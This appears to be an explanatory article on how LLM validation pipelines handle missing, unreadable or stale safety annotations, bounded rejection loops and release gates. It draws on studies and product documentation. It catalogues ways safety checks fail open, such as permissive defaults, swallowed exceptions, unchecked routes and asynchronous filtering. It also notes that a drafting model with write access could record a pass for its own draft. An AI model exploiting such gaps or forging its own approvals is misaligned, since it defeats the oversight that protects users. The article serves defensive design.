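# Missing safety annotations and bounded rejection loops in LLM validation pipelines

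## What is a missing safety annotation, and what does failing closed mean?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text, and other programs now act on much of that text before anyone reads it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 places in 40 popular open-source agent systems where the code calls a model. It found that 48% of the outputs can determine what the program does next or run as code, and that 73% of those never reach a person.

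An LLM validation pipeline is software that checks such an output before it takes effect, records what each check found, and uses those records to decide whether the output may go ahead. One such record is a *safety annotation*, a machine-readable note that a named check ran on a particular output or action, together with the result. An annotation is missing when the pipeline needs that record and has none. The check may never have run, or its result may have been lost on the way. The pipeline usually can't tell which, but it still has to act. It *fails closed* if it refuses or halts, and *fails open* if it carries on as though the check had passed.

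### From request to terminal outcome

For example, a company uses an assistant to draft replies to customers. A customer sends a request asking where a refund is. The model drafts a reply, which is only a candidate output at this stage, and two validators check it. A *validator* is any component that produces an annotation. It can be a fixed rule (such as a pattern that matches card numbers), a classifier trained to sort text into categories, or another language model instructed to judge the output. Here one validator checks for harmful content and the other for personal data, such as a different customer's address. Each writes an annotation containing a *verdict*, which is either pass or fail.

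Real annotations contain a little more detail than that. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* documents the ones that come with models on the company's cloud service. For each of four harm categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm), the annotation gives a severity from "safe" to "high" and a true-or-false value for whether the service filtered the text. For personal data, it gives three true-or-false values: detected, filtered and redacted. Customers can also set some of the filters to an "annotate" mode, which flags problems without blocking anything.

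So an annotation stops nothing by itself. Outputs are stopped at the *release gate*, the single point in the code that lets an output take effect, which in the example is the step that sends the email. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) likewise distinguish verification, which observes and reports a violation, from enforcement, which also intervenes. They note that the literature tends to call both "runtime monitoring". The distinction matters in practice because even excellent validators can't stop an output if the gate doesn't act on their results.

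The gate is best written as ordinary code, even when a validator is a language model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes this arrangement for self-improving agents. A model reviews their work as an adviser, but its approval cannot override a rejection by fixed code. For the customer replies, the gate needs to check only that both annotations exist, belong to this draft, and carry a pass.

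If the condition holds, the pipeline sends the reply. Otherwise, it returns the draft to the model, normally with a reason, and requests a new one. This cycle is a *rejection loop*. The example allows at most three drafts, a limit called the *attempt cap*, and a member of staff takes over after the third rejection. A *terminal outcome* is a state in which the pipeline stops work on a request: release, refusal, or transfer to a person.

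### Five states of an annotation

When the gate looks for the personal-data annotation on a draft, it can meet any of five situations.

| State | What the gate finds | What this establishes about the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | A verdict of "no personal data" | The validator examined this text and found nothing |
| Fail | A verdict of "personal data present" | The validator examined this text and found something |
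| Missing | No annotation | Nothing |
| Unreadable | A reply from the validator that yields no verdict | Nothing, although the validator did run |
| Stale | A verdict on an earlier version of the text | Nothing certain, because the text has changed since |

Checking a draft and finding no problem is different from not checking it. A pass is fallible evidence about the draft, while a missing annotation is evidence only about the pipeline. They are easy to confuse because they can look identical in the data. A validator that lists problems returns an empty list for a clean draft, and a validator that crashed leaves an empty list too.

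Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a product in which a response that passed the filter can look much like one that was never filtered. When every output passes, the response contains no moderation details. When the filtering system is down or too slow, the request still completes without filtering and returns the same success code. The only sign of the failure is an error entry in the part of the response reserved for filter results, and Microsoft advises developers to check for it. A program that checks only whether the filter flagged anything will treat both responses alike. More recent versions of the interface return annotations in all scenarios, which is a better design because a clean output is explicitly marked "safe" and a missing annotation can't be mistaken for a pass.

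Unreadable annotations come mostly from validators that are language models, because they answer in text and a program has to extract the verdict. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of moderation filters and attack detectors, counted a response only if a verdict could be read from it. Across 19 systems and six test sets built around attempts to trick a model, 2.16% of prompts produced a response with no readable verdict. Most of these were written refusals or truncated replies. Another 44 prompts, out of roughly 400,000, got no response. In that benchmark, at least, unreadable annotations outnumbered missing ones by about two hundred to one, so a pipeline that checked only for missing responses would have overlooked nearly all the failures.

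OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b did worse than the average. It gave no verdict for 19.7% of the harmful and harmless requests sent for ordinary moderation, usually because it wrote a refusal instead of a classification. The number of prompts without a verdict also varied between 260 and 299 across identical runs, even with sampling randomness turned off, so a developer can't list the problem inputs in advance and work around them.

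Worse, a program can misread a reply without detecting the error. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) gives an example involving guard models, which are trained to label text safe or unsafe. The paper takes each verdict from the probabilities that the guard assigns to the two labels at the position where its answer should begin. One guard wrote two line breaks first, so reading the very first position gave a block rate of zero for a guard that in fact blocks almost everything. The paper's remedy is to measure the total probability on the two labels and record a format failure when it deviates from one. Without some such test, an unreadable verdict appears in the data as a pass.

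Stale annotations are probably the easiest to overlook, because every field is present and well formed. Suppose the second draft passes both checks, and a later step then inserts order details from a database, which might include a phone number. The annotations still record a pass, but they cover the draft as it was before the insertion. The gate can catch this only if each annotation identifies the exact text it covers.

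### Failing closed

A gate that fails closed handles missing, unreadable and stale annotations as it handles a fail: the draft does not go out. Park, Kim and Shim (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, spell this out for a language-model validator. Their system screens developers' prompts for passwords and confidential material before a coding assistant receives them, so it sits at the input end of a pipeline, but the rule carries over to outputs directly. The prompt stays blocked if the validator:

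- gives no answer within a time limit, ten seconds by default;
- returns something other than valid JSON (a structured text format), or a reply without a recognised decision;
- can't be reached because of a network, authentication or service error;
- returns a decision value that the program doesn't know.

*AuthGuard-R* (2026), which describes a gate for robots controlled by a language model, has a similar list. The gate rejects when fields are missing, state is stale or the policy checker crashes, as well as for clearer violations such as an invalid signature.

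Park and colleagues justify their rule on the grounds that a missed detection exposes data irreversibly, while a false alarm only inconveniences a developer. This argument works well for passwords and most customer emails, but it is weaker wherever a refusal can itself do serious damage.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included this idea, under the name "fail-safe defaults", among eight design principles for computer security in 1975. They credited it to a suggestion E. Glaser had made ten years earlier. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates it with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to get in. A computer system that follows the principle denies access unless a rule permits it.

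Saltzer and Schroeder argued for this by considering what happens when the designer makes a mistake. People quickly notice a mistake in a rule that grants permission, because it tends to shut out someone who should have got in, whereas a mistake in a rule that excludes people tends to admit someone it should have stopped, which can go unnoticed in normal use.

The customer-reply gate can work by exclusion, releasing a draft unless a validator reported a problem, or by permission, releasing it only if both validators reported a pass on that text. When both validators work and nothing alters the draft after the checks, both rules produce the same result for every email. The results differ only when an annotation is missing, unreadable or stale, so a developer who tests the gate only with good and bad drafts will see no difference.

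Failing closed does not catch verdicts that are present and readable but wrong. A *false acceptance* occurs when a validator passes an output it should have rejected, and a *false rejection* occurs when it rejects one it should have passed. On *PolicyGuard*'s main test of 927 prompts, the validator passed 13 of the 368 it should have rejected and rejected 17 of the 559 it should have passed. Some validators make one of these errors far more often than the other. In the moderation tests by Waibl and colleagues, Google's ShieldGemma-2B flagged none of the harmless requests but only 18.3% of the harmful ones. Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, flagged 89.6% of the harmful requests at its default setting but also 20.3% of the harmless ones.

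A refusal caused by a missing verdict is neither kind of error, since no validator judged the text. Such refusals are worth counting separately, as *PolicyGuard* shows. Only 834 of the validator's 927 replies were valid JSON. Park and colleagues used a more forgiving parser to recover decisions from the other 93, so their error rates describe a more lenient system than the rule about invalid JSON suggests. Strictly applied, that rule would have blocked all 93 prompts, about a tenth of the test, regardless of their content.

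### Why one rule is not enough

The pipelines discussed here must halt or refuse if a required annotation is missing or in a form the gate can't use. If candidates keep failing, the cycle must end after a fixed number of attempts.

Either rule is easy to satisfy without the other. A pipeline could avoid releasing anything unsafe by looping forever, or make sure it always finishes by releasing everything, but neither approach would help the customer waiting for a refund.

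The first rule also creates cases that the second must handle. If the personal-data validator goes down overnight, every draft lacks an annotation, so the gate refuses each one and the model writes another. Rewriting can't help because the fault is in the validator. Without a cap, the pipeline keeps paying for new drafts until somebody notices. With a cap of three drafts, the request goes to a colleague's queue after the third is refused.

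The cap can also undo the first rule. A developer who wants every customer to get an answer might have the pipeline send the last draft once the attempts run out. If the validator is broken, the pipeline then sends an unchecked email after two extra drafts. When the pipeline reaches the cap, it therefore has to refuse or transfer the case to a person.

The limit of three must also hold in practice. An *effective bound* is a limit that covers the whole repeated path and does not depend on what the model outputs. A prompt instruction to "try at most three times" is not an effective bound, because the model may ignore it. A counter that resets whenever the pipeline restarts the request also doesn't qualify.

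## How does a missing annotation come to be read as approval?

A missing annotation is usually read as approval because of two faults: something keeps the annotation from reaching the release gate, and the gate's code then treats its absence as a pass. Developers can't prevent every missing annotation, since any validator on a network is sometimes slow or down, but treating one as a pass is an ordinary programming error.

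### How annotations go missing

Suppose the personal-data validator in the customer-reply example runs on another company's servers. It may respond too late, be down, or refuse the request because the pipeline has sent too many. In each case the pipeline has a draft but no verdict.

Many organisations run their validators in a gateway, a program that passes requests and replies between applications and the companies that host the models. *Guardrail Behavior*, a page in the AISIX gateway's documentation, lists ten kinds of validator that can fail to answer because they depend on an outside service or on the customer's own script. Even a keyword filter, which depends on neither, can't give a verdict on a request that the gateway can't parse.

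A setting called `fail_open` determines what AISIX does next. Version 0.11.0 changed the default from letting the unchecked request through to blocking it. Upgrading can still weaken a check. The setting used to have no effect on keyword and personal-data filters, so a customer could leave it at "true" on one of them without consequence. After the upgrade, that unchanged setting lets unreadable requests through.

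An annotation can also get lost before it reaches the calling program. Programs usually read a model service's response through a client library, which converts the response into named fields and may drop any field its developers didn't know about. The gateway project LiteLLM had this problem with a field that named the model chosen for a request. According to the notes for *v1.100.0*, the developers removed the field because common client libraries strip unknown fields, so it had never reached callers. That field had nothing to do with safety, but a gateway that attached its safety verdicts the same way would lose them too.

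Safety annotations have also disappeared this way. Microsoft's Azure service returns one set of annotations for the prompt and another for the output. The client library go-openai passed on only the output set until October 2024, when its maintainers accepted a change from juliomartinsdev (2024), *add jailbreak filter result, add ContentFilterResults on output*. Before then, programs using the library could not read the prompt annotations that Azure sent.

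AISIX doesn't check anything sent through its file-upload and file-download routes, regardless of which validators the customer has set up or how strict their settings are. A passage that a filter would block in a chat message therefore goes through unchecked in an uploaded file. The usage log doesn't show that the check was skipped, because the fields for check results are just left empty.

AISIX also doesn't check the reasoning that some models write before their answer. Older versions checked that reasoning on a few routes by accident, so a rule that used to block certain replies may have stopped blocking them.

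Other gaps depend on how the customer has arranged the models. A validator that covers one model doesn't run when a request addresses a group containing that model, even if the group passes the request to that model. A validator that covers every name of the form `openai/*` stops covering `openai/gpt-4o` once somebody registers that name separately. If somebody deletes a validator's last model, team or key assignment, it checks nothing, although its setting may still be "enabled". AISIX logs one warning about this.

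OpenAI describes a similar limit in its guide for agent developers. When several agents work in a chain, input checks run only for the first agent and output checks only for the agent that produces the final output. An agent in the middle could send an email without either kind of check, so OpenAI recommends placing validation next to the tool that sends the email. On Azure, the content filter does not cover audio models such as Whisper.

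None of these gaps raises an error, because no component has failed. In that respect they are worse than an outage, which somebody will probably notice.

### What Azure returns when its filter did not run

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models, is the service described earlier that returns text unfiltered when its content filter is down or too slow. In the example on Microsoft's current page, the response contains the generated text, a *finish reason* (which records why the text ended) and a `content_filter_results` object. That object holds an error instead of verdicts. The error has the code `content_filter_error` and the message "The contents are not filtered".

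A real response can be harder to interpret. A customer posted one on Microsoft's community forum in January 2025 (henry_coding101, 2025, *Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error*). The customer had set up a blocklist for a Cantonese word for wrist-cutting. The list blocked prompts containing the word but not outputs, because the output filter had not run, as the posted response shows.

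The error in that response was under `content_filter_result`, without the final "s". The response also had a `content_filter_results` field, but it was empty. The finish reason was "stop", the value for text that ended normally. The prompt's annotations were complete and rated the prompt "safe" in all four harm categories.

A program could run several sensible-looking checks on this response and still release the text. The finish reason doesn't indicate a problem. The `content_filter_results` object is empty, so a search for violations finds none, and neither does a search for an error, which Microsoft now advises. A program that carelessly searched the whole response for harm categories would find the prompt's clean annotations and treat them as the output's.

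The two spellings seem to come from a change in the interface or its documentation. An older page, Microsoft's *Content filtering*, used the singular name in the same example where the current page uses the plural. Both examples show the older text-completion interface, while the customer was using the chat interface, so it isn't clear which name a chat response would use for this error today. A program that looks for only one name could miss the error.

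An empty result can also have more mundane causes. Microsoft's *Content streaming* mentions that the customer may not have enabled annotations, or that the program may use a version of the interface that doesn't support them.

Microsoft recommends the version dated 2024-02-01 for production use, but its check for personal data needs 2025-01-01-preview or later. In the customer-reply example, a company that followed the recommendation and overlooked this requirement would never receive the personal-data annotation. If its gate released every draft that no validator had flagged, its emails would go out without that check. A gate that required the annotation would refuse every email, and the company would find its mistake on the first day.

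### Text that arrives before its annotation

Many applications show a reply piece by piece while the model is still writing it, which is called *streaming*. By default, Azure holds back each piece until the filter has checked it. Customers can instead choose an asynchronous filter, which runs alongside while Azure sends each word as soon as the model produces it. Microsoft once restricted this option to approved customers, but all customers can now use it.

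With the asynchronous filter, text and annotations travel in separate messages. An annotation message contains only verdicts and a start and end position, counted in characters from the beginning of the prompt. The program has to match those positions to text it has already received. If the filter finds a violation, Azure stops the stream, and Microsoft guarantees the signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text.

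One of Microsoft's sample streams shows how a program can act too early. A user asks "What is color?" and the model answers. An annotation arrives for characters 44 to 198, and later the finish reason "stop" arrives. Azure sends the last annotation, which runs to character 571, only after "stop". A program that treated "stop" as the end of the response would act before that annotation came.

In the other sample, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The first annotation of the output covers characters 65 to 1,056 and rates them safe for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The next annotation covers the same characters and flags copyrighted text, and Azure ends the stream. So one clean annotation for a passage doesn't mean that every check on it has finished, and a gate that waited for only the first annotation would have let the lyrics through.

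Amazon's model service offers the same choice. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that in asynchronous mode a user may see inappropriate content until the scan completes and that this mode can't mask sensitive information.

Microsoft recommends its default mode for uses such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. It suggests the asynchronous filter for uses such as internal development tools, provided that the application can remove text it has already displayed. A pipeline that emails text to a customer cannot remove it afterwards. Pipelines that act on text rather than display it therefore have to wait for the complete set of annotations, which gives up the speed that asynchronous filtering was meant to provide.

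### How code turns a gap into a pass

Perhaps the simplest coding error is a permissive default. Azure reports blocked text with `filtered: true`, so a developer may write code that looks for `filtered` and defaults to `false` if the field is missing. In Go, this can happen without anyone writing a default, because a plain Boolean field is `false` when the incoming data doesn't contain it. A Go program can therefore have the same value for a clean output and for one that no filter examined.

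Another error is testing for one particular word. STORM, an open-source system that researches a topic and writes an encyclopedia-style article about it, first asks a model whether the topic is appropriate. The model is supposed to answer either "Yes." or "No." with a numbered reason. Weng and colleagues found that the code checks only whether the reply begins with "No". It approves the topic after any other reply, including a lower-case "no", an empty reply, and a refusal such as "I can't help with that".

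The refusal is the most worrying of these because a model is probably most likely to refuse the topics the check is meant to stop. The test can also mistake an approval for a rejection. STORM would treat "None of these reasons applies" as a rejection because it begins with "No".

If STORM's call to the model raises an *exception*, the signal a program produces when an operation fails, the same function tells the user that the input is inappropriate. So the check fails closed when the call fails, but fails open when the model answers in an unexpected form. The developers evidently planned only for failures that raise an exception.

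Other programs swallow the exception, meaning they catch it and return a normal value in its place. The rest of the program then has no sign that anything failed.

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, has an optional policy check with this flaw. When a user turns it on, a model compares the tool call that the agent wants to make with a security policy and gives one of three answers: allow, deny, or leave the decision to the user. If the tool has no policy of its own, the model judges the call against an empty one. The function that runs the check returns ALLOW if the model's reply is empty or doesn't parse, or if the request fails. Five of its six return paths allow the call, and only a reply that parses can deny it.

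Two later guards in Gemini CLI fail closed, blocking the call if a checker raises an exception. But the policy check has already converted its failure into an ordinary ALLOW, so the guards receive no exception from it and don't block on its failure. A reviewer who read only the guards would wrongly conclude that the program fails closed. Guards like these can block on a failure only if it is still recognisable as one when it reaches them.

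Skyvern, a system that operates web browsers, has a different fault. Weng and colleagues tested a case in which the policy engine denied a click in every run. The code that carries out clicks never checks that decision.

### How common these errors are

These cases come from the study introduced earlier, which covered 496 model calls in 40 systems. It is unusually informative because it tried to measure missing checks. A missing check leaves no trace in the code, and an analyst who starts by reading the code tends to overlook whatever its developers overlooked. Weng and colleagues therefore worked out what each call needed separately from what its code did.

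They used four AI agents, all running on the model GPT-5.6 Sol and each working in isolation:

- A specification agent read the code and described the purpose of the call, leaving out how its existing checks worked.
- A derivation agent saw only that description and listed the constraints that the call needed, which together form its *expected contract*.
- An extraction agent saw only the code and listed the constraints that it actually enforced.
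- A comparison agent received the description and both lists, and judged whether the code met each expected constraint.

The derivation agent could include a constraint only if it gave a concrete example of a failure the constraint would prevent, and the constraint could not interfere with any legitimate reply. Without these requirements, a long list of desirable checks would have made any program look bad.

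Three of the paper's authors reviewed the agents' work, making 17,428 judgments in all. Agreement between the two who worked independently, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement. The code and contract weren't perfectly separated, because the description came from an agent that had read the code. Reviewers flagged 48 descriptions that weren't neutral about the implementation, but leaving those out changed the share of unmet constraints by less than one percentage point.

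The expected contracts contained 2,699 constraints, and the programs failed to meet 63% of them. Most of these failures were partial, with the program checking the right property but only for some values, conditions or paths. They made up 39% of all expected constraints. Another 15% had no counterpart in the code, and the program enforced 4% too late or too weakly. The remaining 5% were *conflicting*, meaning that the code permitted what the constraint forbade. Constraints on what a program should accept from the model were unmet most often, at 72%.

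At 82% of the call sites, code checked something both before and after the call, but only 5.3% of sites (26 of 492) met their whole contract. The second figure is a harsh measure because the average site had between five and six expected constraints, and one incomplete check was enough to disqualify it. The median is fairer but still low, at a third of the contract met.

The kinds of checks that developers write may partly explain this. Among constraints for handling replies, the study counted 557 that extract or tidy the usable part, 479 that deal with errors or retry, and only 114 that test whether a value belongs to an allowed set or range. Most of this code exists to keep the program running. After a bad reply, the program needs some value to continue with, and a default is the easiest to supply.

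Weng and colleagues classified 146 of the unmet constraints, at 128 call sites in 30 of the 40 systems, as fail-open handling. This pattern accounted for 57 of the 130 conflicting verdicts (44%), a larger share than it had of all gaps.

However, the study's count of 146 covers any case where a program should reject an invalid reply but takes a default instead, whatever that default is. One example is JARVIS, which uses a language model to call on other AI models to complete a task. If the reply to a certain question contains no "yes", JARVIS makes no tool call. That may be a bug, but doing nothing is very different from Gemini CLI's default of ALLOW. The number of safety checks that wrongly approve must therefore be lower than 146, but the published categories don't show how much lower.

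### How often they do damage

The same study also gives reasons not to exaggerate the danger. It followed each gap to the code that used the model's output, and classed the gap as exploitable if a bad value could get there and take effect without meeting another check. Only 23 of the 146 fail-open gaps (16%) were exploitable, about the same share as for gaps of all kinds (17%).

For each exploitable gap, the study then checked whether the path to harm would stay open if the code enforced the missing constraint. For the 23 fail-open gaps, enforcement narrowed the path in one case and closed it in none. This is because the study assigns every gap its output's path to harm, even when the gap has nothing to do with the harmful value. For instance, a rule that rejects empty replies does not stop a harmful reply that is complete and well formed.

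The count of 23 also depends on a rule that excluded faults a program reaches only with non-default settings. Gemini CLI's policy check is opt-in, so a fault in it would not count. The exclusion makes sense for estimating risk in a standard installation, but less so for users who have switched the check on, presumably to rely on it.

Another rule excluded faults in extraction, parsing or retry code that all of a program's outputs share, understandably, since such a fault doesn't belong to any one output. But shared parsing code is a natural place for a permissive default, and a mistake there can affect every validator whose replies pass through it.

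Across all types of gap, the rule on settings removed 84 and the rule on shared code removed 30. The paper doesn't report how many of these were fail-open gaps, so the two rules could have removed many of the other 123 fail-open gaps or very few. Further rules excluded cases where a later check would stop the bad value, or where the only effect was a failed run or lower quality. Those exclusions are easier to accept, although a later check protects only as long as it keeps working.

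The study's definition of harm probably also leaves out the most common cause of a missing annotation, which is a validator timing out. The definition covers bad values that come from an attacker's input or a model's mistake, but a validator that times out produces no value. The figures therefore show little about what happens when a validator is down for an afternoon and the pipeline sends every draft unchecked, including some that contain another customer's address.

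For a developer mainly worried about attacks, though, the results suggest starting instead with programs that carry out an action without properly checking that the model was allowed to choose it. This fault appeared in 26 of the exploitable gaps, and enforcing the check closed or narrowed the path to harm in 23 of them.

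## How can a pipeline be built so that nothing is released without its annotations?

The most dependable release gate lets an output through only if every required check has reported a pass. It also blocks outputs after failures its developer didn't anticipate, which matters because nobody can list every way an annotation might get lost.

### The release rule

The rule for the customer-reply example takes fewer than thirty lines of pseudocode. Here `email` means the complete message, including the recipient and any attachments.

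```
REQUIRED = {
  "harmful_content": { validator: "harm-check 4.2", policy: "2026-11" },
  "personal_data":   { validator: "pii-check 3.1",  policy: "2026-11" }
}

function state(annotation, email, required):
    if annotation does not exist:        return MISSING
    current = annotation.hash == sha256(email)
          and annotation.validator == required.validator
          and annotation.policy == required.policy
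          and now() < annotation.expires_at
    if not current:                      return STALE
    if annotation.verdict == "pass":     return PASS
    if annotation.verdict == "fail":     return FAIL
    return UNREADABLE

function release(email, annotations):
    if REQUIRED is empty:                return REFUSE
    for each name in REQUIRED:
        if state(annotations[name], email, REQUIRED[name]) != PASS:
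            return REFUSE
    send(email)
    return RELEASED
```

The `state` function sorts each annotation into one of the five states introduced earlier, and `release` sends the email only if every required annotation is PASS.

`state` recognises only two verdicts, "pass" and "fail", and its last line marks anything else as unreadable. That includes an empty reply, a written refusal, and a new verdict that somebody added to the validator without telling the gate's developer. STORM's topic check, by contrast, approves anything it doesn't recognise as a rejection.

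The programming language can reintroduce a permissive default. Go and C#, for example, typically number a set of named values from zero, and an unset variable has the value zero. If PASS comes first in the set, an annotation that was never set counts as a pass. Putting UNREADABLE first avoids this.

The loop in `release` runs over the required annotations rather than the ones that arrived. The shorter rule "release if every annotation is a pass", which a developer might well write, would release every email if both validators were down. No annotations would arrive, and logic and most programming languages treat any statement about every member of an empty list as true. The list of required annotations might also be empty because a configuration file failed to load, and the first line of `release` guards against this.

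The list also has to be kept separate from the validators. Netresearch's *ADR-085* (2026), a published design record for a software package that connects websites to language models, describes a more convenient approach, in which validators, called guardrails, become active when they are placed in a certain folder. This makes checks easy to add, but if someone deletes a guardrail by mistake, the pipeline has no record that it was needed and keeps running without it. With a separate list, the same mistake would block every response until somebody fixed it.

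A required list covers only the checks that someone put on it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) cites AgentSpec, a system in which a language model wrote safety rules for agents and produced only about 71% of the rules needed. The figure may not carry over to lists of validators, because those rules were about agents' behaviour, but it is a reason for a person to review the list.

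Finally, `send` comes after all the checks, so if the gate's own code crashes during a check, the email isn't sent, just as if the gate had refused it. This holds only if the calling program doesn't respond to the crash by sending the email itself.

### More than two verdicts

Some pipelines need verdicts that also determine what happens next. Netresearch's design has five:

| Verdict | What the pipeline does |
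|---|---|
| ALLOW | Passes the response on |
| REDACT | Rewrites the response and continues checking |
| RETRY | Asks the model again, once, and checks the new response |
| REQUIRE_APPROVAL | Raises an exception that the calling program can route to a person |
| DENY | Raises an exception that blocks the response |

A richer set like this works with the release rule as long as only ALLOW counts as a pass. REDACT needs the most care because it changes the text. If one guardrail approves a response and the next one rewrites it, the first has not checked the new version. According to the record, later guardrails can check the rewritten text, but there is no mention of rerunning the earlier ones. Skipping those checks is probably harmless if the rewrite only masks a password, but less so if it rephrases whole sentences.

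None of the five values covers a guardrail that couldn't reach a decision. If a guardrail depends on an outside service that times out, its developer has to pick one of the five or raise an error, and picking ALLOW would recreate the fault in Gemini CLI's policy check. A sixth value, such as NO_VERDICT, would explicitly record the missing decision and let the gate decide how to handle it.

### Twenty-five cases and one release

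Two annotations with five possible states each give 25 combinations. The rows below show the harmful-content annotation, and the columns the personal-data annotation. An asterisk marks a refusal where neither validator has reported a fail on the current email.

| | Pass | Fail | Missing | Unreadable | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | **Release** | Refuse | Refuse* | Refuse* | Refuse* |
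| **Fail** | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| **Missing** | Refuse* | Refuse | Refuse* | Refuse* | Refuse* |
| **Unreadable** | Refuse* | Refuse | Refuse* | Refuse* | Refuse* |
| **Stale** | Refuse* | Refuse | Refuse* | Refuse* | Refuse* |

In nine of the cases, at least one validator has reported a problem, so almost any gate would refuse to release the email. The 15 cases marked with an asterisk are harder. A gate that releases an email unless it finds a fail would release it in all 15 (assuming the stale verdicts were passes), for a total of 16 cases instead of one.

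The difference grows with the number of checks. With *n* required annotations there are 5ⁿ combinations. The release rule allows exactly one of them, while a gate that blocks only fails allows 4ⁿ, which is 64 of 125 for three annotations and 256 of 625 for four. These figures count possible combinations, not emails, and most emails never have a gap. They matter mainly to a developer who writes separate code for each kind of gap, because every new check multiplies the cases to get right. The release rule stays the same length, and the table for two checks is small enough to test in full.

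The pipeline should still log whether a fail or a missing annotation caused a refusal, because the model needs to write a new draft after a fail, but the validator needs to run again on the same draft if the annotation is missing.

### Binding an annotation to what it describes

To let the gate recognise a stale annotation, each one in the example records what the validator examined, the versions of the validator and its policy, and an expiry time:

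```
check:       personal_data
verdict:     pass
hash:        (SHA-256 value of the email)
validator:   pii-check 3.1
policy:      2026-11
expires_at:  2026-12-05 14:10
```

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, and in practice changing even one character produces a different value. Here is how it catches the late insertion described earlier:

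1. The model writes a second draft. Both validators pass it, and both annotations store its hash.
2. A later step inserts order details from a database, including a phone number.
3. The gate computes the hash of the email it is about to send. The result doesn't match the stored value, so both annotations are stale and the gate refuses.
4. The pipeline runs both validators on the finished email, and the personal-data validator now has a chance to find the phone number.

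The hash must cover everything the verdict depends on. A customer's address is harmless in an email to that customer but a leak in an email to anyone else, so if the hash covered only the text, the pass would stay valid even if the recipient changed. The gate also has to send the same copy that it hashed. If it reloads the email from the database after hashing it, another program could change the email in between.

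Even a harmless edit, such as a different line break or an updated company signature, makes both annotations stale and blocks the release. Developers can avoid most of these blocked releases by finishing all formatting before the validators run.

The validator and policy versions deal with changes to the check. If the company tightens its personal-data rules at noon, an email that passed at 11:59 hasn't passed the new rules, even though its text hasn't changed. Claude Code, a coding agent with a mode in which a classifier reviews its proposed actions, handles changes to both the check and the item being checked. According to Anthropic's documentation, if a user switches permission modes while a check is pending, Claude Code discards any verdict that the new mode would not have requested and either asks the user or denies the action. It can also deny an action if a customer's own script alters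 it after the review.

An expiry time on each annotation protects against changes in facts outside both the email and the check, such as a customer's consent to receive certain information, which can be withdrawn. The expiry time should be shorter if such facts change quickly. Ten minutes is generous for an email that normally goes out within seconds.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, has an expiry field of this kind, although its purpose is to control caching. Its schema gives the lifetime in milliseconds from the moment the client receives the response, and a value of zero means that the response is stale immediately. Because the lifetime is counted from receipt, the two computers' clocks don't have to match. The pseudocode above compares clock times instead, so a validator whose clock runs an hour fast would produce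 annotations that last an hour too long.

The direction of the comparison also matters. The pseudocode checks whether the annotation is still valid, rather than whether it has expired. In JavaScript, a greater-than or less-than comparison with a missing field is always false. If an annotation has no expiry time, the validity check therefore returns false and the gate rejects it. An expiry check would also return false, but the gate would then treat the annotation as unexpired and accept it indefinitely.

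A hash shows what a validator examined, but not that a validator wrote the annotation. If the drafting model can write to the annotation store, it can record a pass for its own draft. To prevent this, either only the validators should have write access, or each validator should sign its annotations and the gate should check the signature, as the robot gate in *AuthGuard-R* does.

Approval of a tool should also be tied to the exact definition that was reviewed. Apollo MCP Server lets AI agents query a company's data through tools that the company defines. Apollo GraphQL's *Limitations* lists several controls that the product lacks, including a comparison of its live tool definitions with an approved snapshot. The server applies changed definitions while running, with no approval step, so a reviewer can't be sure that agents are still using the approved definition. Apollo advises customers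 to treat the sources of those definitions as trusted. For more protection, a customer could store a hash of each approved definition and refuse any tool whose definition no longer matches.

### One gate on every path

Even a correct release rule protects only the outputs that go through it. Netresearch found a mistake in its own design one day after accepting it. The guardrails ran last, just before the calling program received each response, but an earlier step had already saved the original response in a cache for up to 24 hours. If the model repeated a password, the guardrails masked it for the calling program, but it remained readable in the cache.

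Netresearch moved the guardrails inside both layers that store responses, so redaction and blocking now happen before anything is saved. A release gate must therefore count text as taking effect once it is stored anywhere other programs or people might read it. An email pipeline that writes unchecked drafts to a shared log has the same problem.

Netresearch's design handles streamed responses in a separate component that bypasses the guardrails. Embeddings (lists of numbers that represent text), results from image models and raw data also pass through unchecked. The design record lists these limits, so developers can at least avoid streaming where the checks matter.

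For the customer emails, access rights are probably a better safeguard than documentation. If only the gate has the password for the mail server, a new "quick reply" feature that bypasses the gate can't send anything, and its developer will find the problem on the first test. If any part of the program can send email, each new feature is safe only if its developer remembers to use the gate.

A gate can also cover every path and still check too little. In Claude Code's optional Code Mode, the agent writes a program that makes several tool calls. The classifier reviews the program once before it runs, not each call, so it has to predict what the program will do, including with data the program hasn't fetched yet. Users can add rules that block particular calls, but Anthropic warns that the agent can run shell commands in forms that those rules don't match.

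### What access control adds

Designers of access-control systems faced the same question long before language models: what should happen when no clear answer comes back? OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) is a standard for writing and evaluating rules about who may do what. One component evaluates the rules and another enforces the result, which makes the enforcing component the counterpart of a release gate. It can receive four decisions:

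- **Permit** and **Deny** have their ordinary meanings.
- **NotApplicable** means that no policy matched the request.
- **Indeterminate** means that the evaluation failed, for example because of an error or because a value it needed was missing.

XACML defines three kinds of enforcement point. A *deny-biased* one allows access only after a Permit, and a *permit-biased* one blocks access only after a Deny. The standard does not define how the third, basic kind behaves after NotApplicable or Indeterminate. Its security notes also state that an enforcement point must deny access unless it receives an explicit Permit. This is true only of the deny-biased kind, so a developer who relied on the notes could be wrong about how their product behaves.

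The customer-reply gate needs to be deny-biased. A deny-biased enforcement point must also refuse a Permit that comes with an obligation it can't carry out. If a validator approved an email on condition that the pipeline masked a phone number, and the pipeline couldn't mask it, the gate would not release the email.

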